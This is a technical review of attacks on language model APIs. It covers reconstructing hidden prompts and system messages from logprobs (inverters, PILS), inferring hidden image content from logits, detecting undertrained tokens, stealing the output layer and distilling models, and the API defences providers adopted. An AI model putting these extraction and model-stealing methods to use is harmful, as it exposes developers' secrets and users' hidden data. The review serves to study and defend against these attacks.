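Companies often treat the hidden prompts of their products as trade secrets. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to reconstruct prompts from a language model's next-token probabilities. They first tested how much earlier text affects those probabilities. In each of 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later positions. Far from the change, the likely next tokens had almost the same probabilities as before, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed in many digits.

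They then trained an "inverter", a language model with 222 million weights, on 2.33 million prompts paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave for the next token. The inverter takes the 32,000 probabilities and guesses the prompt. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word, and 23% for the chat version of Llama 2. A similar inverter trained on the chat model's text output recovered none exactly.

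When the inverter failed, it usually got the form of the prompt right but the names wrong. It turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize into a nearly identical one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It also needed almost the whole list of probabilities, and it reconstructed prompts poorly when the researchers kept only the top few, or even most of them.

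This method requires neither W nor the subspace, although knowing the subspace makes the complete lists cheaper to collect. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, a team that included Morris and Finlayson showed that an attacker can do without most of the list as well. Their method, PILS, starts from the difference between two logprobs in the same answer. The number that softmax subtracts from every logit cancels, leaving

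log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

where wᵢ and wᵣ are the rows of W for token i and for a reference token r. Taking d such differences with the same reference token gives d numbers that equal Ah, where A is a square matrix. If A is invertible, these numbers contain all the information in the hidden state. The model calculates all v probabilities from h, so the rest of the list adds nothing.

In the toy model, with token 4 as the reference, the answer (3, −1, 2, 4) gives differences of −1 and −5 for tokens 1 and 2. Somebody who knew W could solve for the hidden state, (3, −1). An attacker without W cannot do this but doesn't need to, because the inverter learns from examples how the d numbers relate to prompts, whatever A is. PILS therefore needs only a rough idea of the width, to decide how many tokens to include, and works without W or the subspace. In practice the researchers used d + 100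 random tokens, because some rows of W were nearly dependent on others.

Because each list is now much shorter, the inverter can use the probabilities from many consecutive tokens of the answer instead of just the first. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each of three methods recovered word for word. O2P is an earlier method that uses only the text of the answer.

| Prompts | Morris and colleagues' best inverter | O2P | PILS, 64 tokens |
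|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

With only the first token's probabilities, PILS recovered 24.3% of the ordinary instructions, so most of the improvement comes from reading further into the answer. A model tends to return to different parts of its prompt as it writes. In one example, the inverter could not identify the word "afraid" in the prompt until the model was about to write "fear". Models without chat training often repeat their prompt outright. For the base version of Llama 2, the best of several plain requests for the prompt recovered more of the code and conversation prompts than PILS did.

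### What limits prompt reconstruction

The PILS paper estimates that each step against GPT-3.5 Turbo takes about 4,600 logprobs, while the older method takes 100,277 in total, so PILS needs fewer for readings of up to 21 steps. But the best results in the table use 64 steps, which would take about 294,000 logprobs, nearly three times as many as the older method.

Training the inverter is a bigger obstacle because it requires the target model's probabilities for about two million known prompts. An attacker can compute these on their own computers if the model is open-weight, as the researchers did. For a closed model of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, collecting 16 steps per prompt would require about 147 billion logprobs, or about 37 billion calls at four logprobs per call.

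An attacker could avoid this by training on one model and attacking another, but PILS transfers poorly. The researchers translated another model's probabilities into the closest ones Llama 2 could have produced, using the tokens both vocabularies share and Llama 2's published W. They then measured the overlap between true and guessed prompts for Mistral 7B, on a scale where 100 means all the tokens match. PILS scored 38 and O2P scored 61. The researchers suspect that PILS learns quirks of the model it trains on, while a method that uses only text has to learn more general clues.

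Products built on open-weight models are easier targets than those built on closed models. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that Qwen and DeepSeek publish weights and sell access to their models, so an attacker could train an inverter on a local copy and use it on the commercial service.

System messages, the standing instructions that companies most want to hide, are much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. On the same overlap scale, PILS scored 89 for ordinary instructions to Llama 2 Chat but 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. A guess with that much overlap may reveal the general purpose of a system message but not its wording.

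Morris and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the only foolproof defence was to return no probabilities and always choose the most probable token. That holds only if the provider also removes the logit bias, because their own method can recover the probabilities from just the top token and a bias. Even without the logit bias, the defence has since become less safe because newer methods work from the text of the answers. O2P came close to Morris and colleagues' inverter on ordinary instructions and beat it on code. *PTP* (2026) describes a model trained on reversed text, which starts from an answer and predicts the preceding tokens until it has written a prompt. It counts any prompt that could have led to the answer as a solution, not only the original. The recovered prompt may be nearly the same as the original if the answer is long and specific, but countless prompts could lead to an answer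 like "Paris".

### What the top 20 reveal about an image

Reconstructing a whole prompt takes thousands of probabilities, but recovering a single fact about the input may take far fewer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues tested this in *What do your logits know?* (2026), using three models that accept images. They showed each model a picture, asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and recorded the logits for the one-word answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from those logits.

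The researchers imitated a commercial API by hiding all but the top 20 logits and assuming that each hidden logit equalled the smallest visible one. The table compares the results for Qwen3-VL-8B with those the classifiers achieved using the logits of about 500 fixed tokens. All rows except the last concern computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

| Fact to predict | Chance | Top 20 only | About 500 tokens |
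|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 48% | 85% |
| Shape | 33% | 64% | 100% |
| Material | 50% | 61% | 82% |
| Size | 50% | 67% | 87% |
| Type of image distortion | 33% | 83% | 100% |
| Whether a photograph includes a person, when the question is about something else | 50% | 58% | 92% |

Some of these facts are in the question itself, which always includes the shape and often the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues could still predict properties that the question did not mention, though less accurately. The last row is a stricter test because the question has nothing to do with people. There, predictions from the top 20 logits were only slightly better than guessing.

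The classifiers identified the colour 84% of the time using only the 35 to 40 tokens that scored highest anywhere in the data. These tokens were the same for every image, whereas an ordinary top-20 list contains different tokens each time. An API that lets customers ask about particular tokens would therefore leak considerably more information than one that returns only the top 20.

The classifiers need labelled examples, but they don't need W or the subspace. About 5,000 queries were enough for nearly the best accuracy, and 100 gave results better than chance. A customer who uploads a photograph learns nothing new from the logprobs, but an application that hides its users' images and passes on the logprobs could reveal more than its developer intended.

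### Tokens that can never come first

W can also show that some tokens can never be the most probable. In the toy model, this is true of token 1 because its row lies halfway between the rows of tokens 3 and 4. It is also true of any token whose row lies inside the shape spanned by the other rows. If the provider always serves the most probable token, such a token never appears in the output, though random sampling may still select it.

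Before 2024, finding these tokens seemed to require the matrix W itself, but Finlayson and colleagues note that the subspace is enough. Multiplying every row by the same matrix G moves the rows, but a point halfway between two rows stays halfway between them, so the matrix an outsider recovers gives the same answer as the true one. Logprobs do not reveal the average row, but this doesn't change the answer either, because leaving it out shifts every row equally.

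Such a list probably has little practical value. Earlier research cited by Finlayson and colleagues found that these tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice. This is unsurprising because, with thousands of dimensions, nearly every row extends further than the others in some direction.

### Tokens that were rare in training

A more common problem is a token that the model can in principle produce but that rarely appeared in its training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that is frequent in the first may be almost absent from the second. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the GPT-2 vocabulary that makes some models behave erratically.

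*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find these tokens from the weights. At each training step, the correct token's score is raised and all the others are lowered, which changes every row of W. The scores of tokens that are never correct are only lowered, so their rows drift in the same direction and end up at small angles to the rows of known unused tokens. In an untied model, unused tokens can also be found from the input matrix, where their rows often end up close to zero. This happens because weight decay steadily shrinks the weights, and training otherwise changes a token's input row only when the token appears in the text.

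Land and Bartolo compared these measures with how often each token occurred in the training data of OLMo, which are public. The measures followed the counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They also gave the model prompts designed to make it repeat a given token. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 still received a probability below 1%, and 175 of those were among the 2% that looked most suspicious from the weights.

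In the models Land and Bartolo tested, such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A Pythia model whose developers had used the same data for the vocabulary and the training had only 14, while Gemma 2B had more than 3,000. These tokens waste space and can cause errors, and Land and Bartolo warn that they may also help people get around a model's safeguards.

### Inferring the training data

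If W shows which tokens were rare in training, it might also show what kind of text the developer used. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies SVD to the output matrices of three open-weight models and lists the tokens that score highest in each of the 30 strongest patterns. In gpt-oss-120b, one pattern consists of punctuation and common words and another of software terms. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest pattern consists of English words printed with the long s (ſ), which was common before the nineteenth century. Several patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B consist of Korean characters. Miyashita concludes that Google trained Gemma on many digitized old books and that Qwen's training data included a lot of Korean.

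A strong pattern in W may mean that the developer used a lot of a certain kind of text, but it is at least as likely that such text shaped the vocabulary and then hardly appeared in training. The rows of rarely trained tokens all drift in one direction, so they should form this kind of tight cluster. Land and Bartolo found tokens with the long s among the undertrained ones in the first Gemma models, and Korean characters that never occur in normal text among those in Qwen1.5. The long-s tokens in Gemma have an average cosine similarity of 0.88.

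The vocabulary itself can be more informative. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to one file of solutions to a word game. They could do this because the developers had published the data used to build the vocabulary, and they did not use the weights.

Another analysis of gpt-oss, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, uses the lengths of the rows in the "embedding matrix". This must be the input matrix, because some of its rows are more than 200 units long. No row of the output matrix can be longer than that matrix's largest singular value, which Miyashita gives as 21.8. About 936 rows are only around 2 units long, and most of them belong to reserved tokens and to bytes that normal text never contains. Some of the longest rows for non-English tokens belong to the names of Chinese gambling and pornography sites.

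Readers objected that row length depends on many things besides frequency, including how the developer applied weight decay and whether the input and output matrices are tied. The parameter count of gpt-oss-120b shows that its matrices are not tied, but the rest of the objection still applies. Miyashita also found Chinese lottery advertisements among the lowest-scoring rows of the model's output matrix and took this as a sign that they were rare in training, whereas the input matrix suggests that very similar tokens were common.

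The post has better evidence from a test that requires no weights. Its author asked GPT-5 to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens. A language model receives each token as a single unit, without its characters, so it can hardly translate a token that did not appear in its training data. GPT-5 recognized some of the tokens, including the name of a pornographic video category, but not others. The tokens it recognized tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.45. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained on text from GitHub, but strings that are common there may be common everywhere.

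This is more than OpenAI has disclosed. Its *gpt-oss* documentation describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. The documentation also confirms that the model's vocabulary is an extension of the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. Publishing the *gpt-oss* weights therefore gave outsiders a list of strings to test on those closed models.

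### Which of these analyses would work on a stolen matrix

Nobody seems to have tried these analyses on a matrix recovered through an API, but we can work out mathematically which ones could work. The published extraction recovers the matrix only up to multiplication by an arbitrary invertible matrix G. If G were a rotation, it would be easier to deal with, because a rotation keeps all lengths and angles and changes only the last of the three factors in the SVD.

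| Property | Used by | After a rotation | After an arbitrary G |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row lying among the others | Finlayson and colleagues | Same | Same |
| Angles between rows | Land and Bartolo | Same | Changed |
| Patterns and singular values | Miyashita | Same | Changed |
| Lengths of rows | *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (input matrix) | Same | Changed |

The length of a token's row in the recovered matrix measures how large that token's logits were for the prompts the thief used, which is not what row length means in W. In the toy model, token 1's three logits were 2, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. Its row in the matrix US is (3.46, 1.41), which has a length of √14. With different prompts, the same model would give different lengths.

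Finlayson and colleagues suggested narrowing G to a rotation by assuming that all rows of W have the same length. This assumption cannot be enough for models of production size, because a width of 4,096 leaves about 8.4 million unknowns, while a vocabulary of 100,000 supplies only 100,000 equations. Even if it worked, it would erase the differences in length that some token analyses rely on.

Undertrained tokens may be detectable anyway. Identical rows of W stay identical after multiplication by any G, so a group of unused tokens with nearly equal rows would probably stay close together. The thief also has the logits used to calculate the matrix. Land and Bartolo expect models to give very low scores to tokens that are never correct, so a token that scores extremely low across thousands of varied prompts is a good candidate. This method requires neither W nor the subspace.

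Land and Bartolo tested closed models using only text, by asking them to repeat suspicious strings exactly and looking for failures. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings identified from the weights of open models with a similar vocabulary. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2. This supports the suspicion, raised by a leaked early version, that Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B.

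## How far the stolen layer helps in copying the whole model

An outsider who has recovered the output matrix still can't generate a sentence, because the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state are missing. They could train new layers to replace the missing ones, or try to work out the originals from the model's answers. They could also imitate the model without the matrix, by training their own model on the text an API returns. Carlini and colleagues end their paper by asking whether stealing the layer threatens developers more than such imitation already does, and leave the question open.

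### Training a student around the stolen layer

In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the stolen layer into a complete copy. Their target was distilGPT-2, an open model with six layers and 81 million weights. They recovered its output matrix by applying SVD to its logits and put that matrix, frozen, into student models of five different depths. They then trained each student's inner layers on Wikipedia text until its probabilities resembled the target's. They report that the whole attack took less than 24 GPU-hours.

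| Model | Weights | Perplexity | Increase over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 6 layers | 81.0 million | 1,826 | |
| Student, 4 layers | 67.0 million | 2,013 | 10.3% |
| Student, 5 layers | 74.1 million | 1,982 | 8.6% |
| Student, 6 layers | 81.2 million | 1,959 | 7.3% |
| Student, 7 layers | 88.3 million | 1,922 | 5.3% |
| Student, 8 layers | 95.4 million | 1,940 | 6.3% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The target's perplexity was 1,826, whereas small models that work properly usually score in the tens on this kind of text, so something was probably wrong with the evaluation. The students come close to the target, but a 7% gap between two models that can barely predict the text is weak evidence that one could replace the other.

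Another figure in the paper supports the same conclusion. The KL divergence between the target's probabilities and those of the six-layer student is 15.66, where 0 would mean they were identical. If this is in the usual unit, nats per token, then the student typically assigns the target's likely tokens millions of times less probability than the target does. That is hard to reconcile with a 7% gap in perplexity, so the figure may be a sum over many tokens.

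Gharami and colleagues also report that the six-layer student reproduces 97.6% of the target's "hidden-state geometry", meaning that the two models' hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.976. A thief should not normally be able to get a similarity this high, because the thief knows W only up to the transformation G. Even a student that matched every logit perfectly would have the hidden states G⁻¹h, which generally point in different directions from h. Either the researchers aligned the two sets of states before comparing them, or the student had better information than a thief would.

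The number of queries is also unclear. The abstract gives "under 10k" for recovering the matrix, but the list of contributions gives the same figure for the full attack, which also needs the target's logits for every training prompt. The attack also assumes an API that returns more than d exact logits per query, which means at least 769 for distilGPT-2.

All five students contain the stolen layer. The researchers did not train a student that learned its own output matrix from the same answers, so their results can't show how much the theft contributed. The choice of target would also have made the stolen layer seem more useful than it would be for copying a much larger model. Each extra layer in the table adds 7.1 million weights, which leaves about 38.6 million for the frozen matrix, or nearly half of the six-layer student. DistilGPT-2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for its input embeddings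 and output layer. To copy a model like Kimi K3, a thief would still have to train more than 99.9% of the weights.

The stolen layer probably also helps little at any size when the student learns from complete logits, because the thief calculates W from those same logits and so adds no information to the training data. A student of the right width that matched all the logits would end up with the target's output subspace anyway. Using the stolen layer could save some training time, but it requires the student to be as wide as the target, so a thief who wants a narrower and cheaper copy cannot simply plug W in. The student also needs an extra d × d matrix after normalization to match the target exactly, because G distorts the sphere on which normalized hidden states lie.

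### What a student learns from logits and from text

An experiment that did not involve stealing the output layer gives better evidence on what a student needs. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then used the fine-tuned model as the teacher and trained students, starting from the original Qwen3-0.6B, to acquire the same skill from different kinds of teacher output.

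| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Share of the skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Teacher's top-k logits on the maths problems | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Teacher's full logits on Wikipedia text | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Teacher's full logits on the maths problems | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 worked answers written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Worked answers and logits together | 45.7% | 102.6% |

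The students trained only on logits were given the teacher's likely next tokens at each point in a prompt, but none of its worked solutions. The worked solutions mattered more than precise probabilities. The student trained on full logits for Wikipedia text matched the teacher's probabilities very closely on such text but recovered only 15% of the skill. Training on worked solutions, which any customer can get as ordinary text, recovered nearly all of it.

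The experiment also provides some evidence about the output matrix, although Nie and colleagues did not set out to test it. Every student began with the weights from which the teacher had been fine-tuned, including an output matrix that was probably very close to the teacher's. A thief who stole W would have a similar matrix but not the rest of the weights. Yet even with all these starting weights, the student that learned from the teacher's top-k logits did hardly better than the one that had no teacher.

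How much the logits help depends on the skill. In a similar test on programming, top-k logits recovered 46% of the teacher's gain and full logits 44%, while the teacher's written answers recovered all of it. A thief who used the output subspace to complete the top-k lists would therefore have gained something in mathematics but nothing in programming. Using the teacher's written answers would have worked better in both.

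These students had the same architecture and starting weights as their teacher, which makes imitation unusually easy. A rival copying a closed model has to start from a different model. When Nie and colleagues used a teacher nearly three times the size of the student, training on top-k logits no longer brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher. They did not test how well skills transfer in that case.

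The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also showed in 2025 that a model can learn reasoning skills by training on reasoning written by another model, without any logits, as Nie and colleagues note.

### Why the next layer is harder

A thief who wants the real inner layers can use W to solve for the hidden state, up to the transformation G, for any prompt whose logits they have. This hidden state is the output of everything below the last layer. But the thief doesn't have the input to the layer just below the last one, and it is hard to work out what a layer does from its outputs alone.

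Because W is linear, the thief could find the output subspace without knowing any hidden states. The layers below contain nonlinear functions, which leave no such simple pattern. This is why Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer.

The small networks that researchers have copied in full consisted of ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. An attacker can find the thresholds by changing the network's input slightly and watching for a sudden change in the slope of its output. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why this fails for language models. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change it by arbitrarily small amounts. The models use activation functions other than ReLU, and they contain attention and normalization, which the methods cannot handle. They are also far larger than any network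 copied this way, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

Khilar argues that no method could recover all the weights from the outputs, because the outputs do not contain enough information to determine them. Khilar's example is a toy model of width 64 with a feed-forward block below the last layer. The first matrix in that block has 32 rows and 64 columns, or 2,048 weights. The inputs to the block vary in only 8 of the 64 directions, so what the matrix does in the other 56 has no effect. That leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 weights, or 87.5%, that nobody can determine from outside. When Khilar changed this part of the matrix, the logits stayed the same to about 14 decimal places. Adding two units that cancelled each other out also changed nothing, so the outputs do not reveal the block's width either.

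The 87.5% figure comes from the toy model's design, since 56 is 87.5% of 64. If the inputs had varied in all 64 directions, this argument would not have shown that any weights were hidden. The measurements on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA showed that the final hidden states of real models vary in nearly all directions. Nobody has shown that the inputs to these models' inner layers are confined to a small share of the directions, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models as an open problem.

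A working copy also doesn't need weights that never affect the output. A thief could fill in the missing 87.5% with any numbers and get the same answers. The argument rules out an exact copy of the developer's weights. It doesn't rule out an equivalent set, but it also doesn't show how to find one.

An outsider might also learn something about the layer below without recovering it. In the toy model, the hidden states spanned 40 dimensions according to SVD but lay on a curved surface of only 7 or 8 dimensions. (Similarly, drawing a circle takes two dimensions, but one number gives any position on it.) By comparing the two counts, a thief could tell that a nonlinear block sits below the last layer and roughly how much information passes through it. Like the width, this is a clue to the design that would not save a thief much work.

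### Recovering inner layers with direct access

The inner parts of a transformer are much less secure when an attacker can feed them numbers directly. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified model that has a single attention head and outputs one number. An attention head gives each position in the text a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and returns a weighted average.

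If the input is a single vector, it gets all the weight, and d such queries reveal how the model turns vectors into answers. With two vectors, softmax depends only on the difference s between their scores, and the weight of the first is

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The attacker can calculate a from the answer and then solve for s, which is log(a / (1 − a)). For example, a weight a of 73% gives a difference s of about 1. Because s is a sum of multiples of the unknown entries in the head's d × d matrix, each query gives one linear equation, and about d² queries determine the whole matrix. For a width d of 4,096, that is about 17 million queries. Real attention heads use matrices of much lower rank, which reduces the number of queries needed.

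The guarantee fails for production models, which have many attention heads per layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that models with different multi-head weights can give the same answers to every input, so queries cannot tell them apart. As with Khilar's toy model, this rules out recovering the developer's exact weights but not building an equivalent model.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked the feed-forward block, which holds most of the weights in a standard layer. Modern models replace ReLU with smooth functions that have no thresholds to find. But these functions are curved, and each unit's output curves only along the direction of its own row of weights. The curvature of the block's output therefore mixes contributions from all these directions. By measuring many such mixtures and looking for the directions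 they share, the researchers could recover the rows, except for their lengths and signs.

They tested this on small transformers that classify images. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered its directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on which smooth function the model used. They then kept these directions fixed, fitted the block's remaining weights using further queries, and put the rebuilt block back into the classifier. The resulting classifier agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

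Measuring the curvature takes 2d² + 1 queries for a block of width d, so 8,193 queries correspond to a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, it would take about 34 million queries per block, or a little over a billion for a model with 32 layers, if one set of measurements per block were still enough. Access is a bigger problem than the number of queries. Hasan and Vassilev assume that the attacker can send any list of numbers into a chosen block and read its raw output. This could happen if a company splits a model across several machines and exposes one part, but an API that takes text and returns text or logprobs does not allow it.

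The curvature method needs inputs that differ by tiny amounts. Stealing W doesn't let a thief supply them, because W only helps in reading the model's final output. In a tied model the thief also gets the input matrix, but can still only choose inputs from its rows, one for each token.

### Learning the behaviour without the layers

Theorists have also looked for ways to copy a model without recovering its layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) starts from a much larger table than the one used to find W. Each row still belongs to one prompt, but it now holds the next-token logits after each of several thousand continuations of that prompt, instead of only the logits that follow the prompt itself.

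W limits the rank of this table very little, because it allows up to d independent directions for each continuation, and so the limit grows with every continuation added. But for a wide range of open models, a table of fairly low rank approximates the full one well. The singular values fall off steadily, and for OLMo-7B the i-th is roughly proportional to 1/i^0.54. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for a given accuracy no matter how many prompts and continuations the table covers, whereas below 0.5 the rank has to grow with the table. An untrained version of a smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.37, so this structure comes from training and not from the architecture.

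In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved that such structure makes a model learnable. Their algorithm chooses prompts, reads the full logits and builds a new model that produces nearly the same text with nearly the same probabilities. The number of queries and the computing time grow only as a power of the rank, vocabulary size and text length. The new model is much simpler than a transformer. It keeps one list of numbers and multiplies it by a different matrix after each token, so it copies the original model's behaviour but none of its weights.

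The proof works only if the approximation improves quickly as the rank increases, but in real models it improves very slowly. When the researchers measured OLMo 2 1B, the error was roughly proportional to 1/rank^0.1, so halving it would require about 1,000 times the rank. They describe copying only one model, TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, a simplified version of the algorithm produced readable but clumsy sentences such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

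In theory, logits can be far more useful than text. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a puzzle that no known efficient method can learn from samples of its text, but that can be learned with logit queries. That puzzle was designed as a worst case, though, and the experiment with mathematics problems shows that useful skills can transfer very well through text.

### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

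In February 2026, three developers described large-scale attempts to imitate their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google concluded from the range of questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and reports none by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

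Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives much larger numbers. It accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

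| Developer | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google | not named | more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | more than 16 million exchanges |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek | no figure in the report by Just Security |

These are the developers' own accounts of their competitors, and the figures count requests, not what the imitators gained from them. Still, the accounts show what people who want to copy a leading model try to collect. In Google's case, it was written reasoning. In Anthropic's case, three companies put great effort into copying a model whose output matrix, W, they probably could not have stolen with the published method. Anthropic's API returned no logprobs when Cai and colleagues surveyed it in March 2025, though that may have changed by the time of the campaigns.

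Extracting W takes a similar number of requests, though the number depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues reported using fewer than 20 million queries to extract the output matrix of ada, a small model even in 2024, and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would take up to 400 million. A company that can send 16 million requests could therefore steal the last layer of a small model if the API exposed enough information. It would get about 50 million weights that can't produce text, instead of 16 million examples of the behaviour it wants to copy.

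### What the stolen layer could still add

On the evidence so far, stealing the layer adds little to the threat of imitation. The only published attempt to build a copy around the stolen layer was not compared with a copy built without it, and student models trained on text alone have recovered nearly all of a skill. An API that returns logprobs also returns text, so anyone who can steal the layer can always train on text alone, which is cheaper.

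The layer could help someone who wants to match a model's probabilities and not just its abilities. Knowing the output subspace reduces the number of queries needed to get complete lists of logits by a factor of v/d, which is about 150 for Qwen3-0.6B. In the experiment with mathematics problems, the student that learned from both text and logits scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the one that learned from text alone. This result is suggestive at best, because each student was trained only three times and the researchers did not separate the effect of the logits from that of the extra Wikipedia text that the student trained on logits also saw.

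Carlini and colleagues also thought that knowing the output layer might improve other attacks on the same model, but they did not test this. The stolen layer would become far more useful if somebody found a way to recover the layer below it from that lower layer's outputs alone, because the stolen layer lets an attacker see those outputs.

It would be fairly simple to test directly on an open model how much the layer helps imitation. Researchers could train several student models with the same query budget. For one, they would use part of the budget to recover W and keep that matrix frozen during training. Another would learn its own matrix, and they would use its whole budget for answers. For the results to be informative about production models, the target would have to be large enough that W makes up only a percent or two of its weights, as in LLaMA 7B, instead of nearly half.

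## How providers restrict their APIs and what the restrictions cost

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized that it would work on the APIs behind products like ChatGPT. They had a working version in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Nine of the 14 researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, both of which were among the companies notified.

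Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had closed a related gap by stopping customers from combining two API options, echo and logprobs. Echo repeated the prompt in the answer. Used with logprobs, it gave the probabilities at every position in the prompt, so one request returned data that would otherwise have taken many. Customers could still use each option separately.

OpenAI responded to the new attack in early March 2024. A customer reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that since 3 March a logit bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer changed the logprobs. A customer in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and noted that the API could now return 20 logprobs instead of five. The web page *llm api probs*, which explains how to rebuild full lists of probabilities, now opens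 with a notice that its methods no longer work because OpenAI calculates the logprobs before it applies the bias.

In the three-token example, a bias of 3 on "banana" would still make the model write "banana" about two thirds of the time. But an API that reports only the top token would now report "Paris" at 66.5%, regardless of the bias. Google also changed its API. Carlini and colleagues say only that the providers' changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

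### What the APIs return now

Two later papers seem to disagree about whether the attack is still possible. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, write that major providers have removed the queries the attack needs. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's customers could still use logit bias to find any token's logprob.

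Both accounts can be right, because there is a fast method and a slow method of using a bias. The fast method involves reading the shifted logprobs, which OpenAI put an end to in March 2024. The slow method involves measuring how much bias a token needs to come first, using only the model's choice of token. Finlayson and colleagues refer to the slow method, and Boyle and colleagues mention in a footnote that it remains possible.

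The evidence about individual providers is older and patchier.

| Provider | Period | What the API returned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | autumn 2025 | logprobs for a handful of models; logit bias available |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | logprobs, but not through every route |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | no logprobs |
| 11 providers surveyed by Cai and colleagues | March 2025 | logprobs from seven, never more than 20 per token |

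The Google entry combines two sources. Zhang, Rando and colleagues analysed logprobs from Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a customer reported getting an error when requesting logprobs for Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible API.

It is less certain what APIs return in late 2026. Fedzechkina and colleagues wrote in October that many APIs for leading models expose the top 20 logits, but they named no provider. A year earlier, Finlayson and colleagues had counted OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs. Logit bias was still available as of 1 October 2026, according to documentation from the marketplace OpenRouter cited in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026). Readers can confirm what a particular model returns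 only in the provider's current documentation.

Twenty logprobs are too few to measure the width, but they can still show which number format a provider uses for the logits. Each format allows only certain values, and softmax shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same constant. Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that turns all 20 logprobs back into values that a given format allows, and they can tell four formats apart with one API call. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a coarser 16-bit format.

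### Limiting the logit bias

The simplest defence is to remove the logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues considered this effective in 2024, since nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it. Carlini and colleagues were less sure that it would last, because they suspected that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could also leak logits over a series of queries.

Customers would lose logit bias, which they use to block unwanted tokens or to make a model choose from a fixed set of answers. Some researchers also use it to imitate fine-tuning on a large model that they cannot train themselves. They fine-tune a small model, measure how its logits change, and add those changes to the large model's logits.

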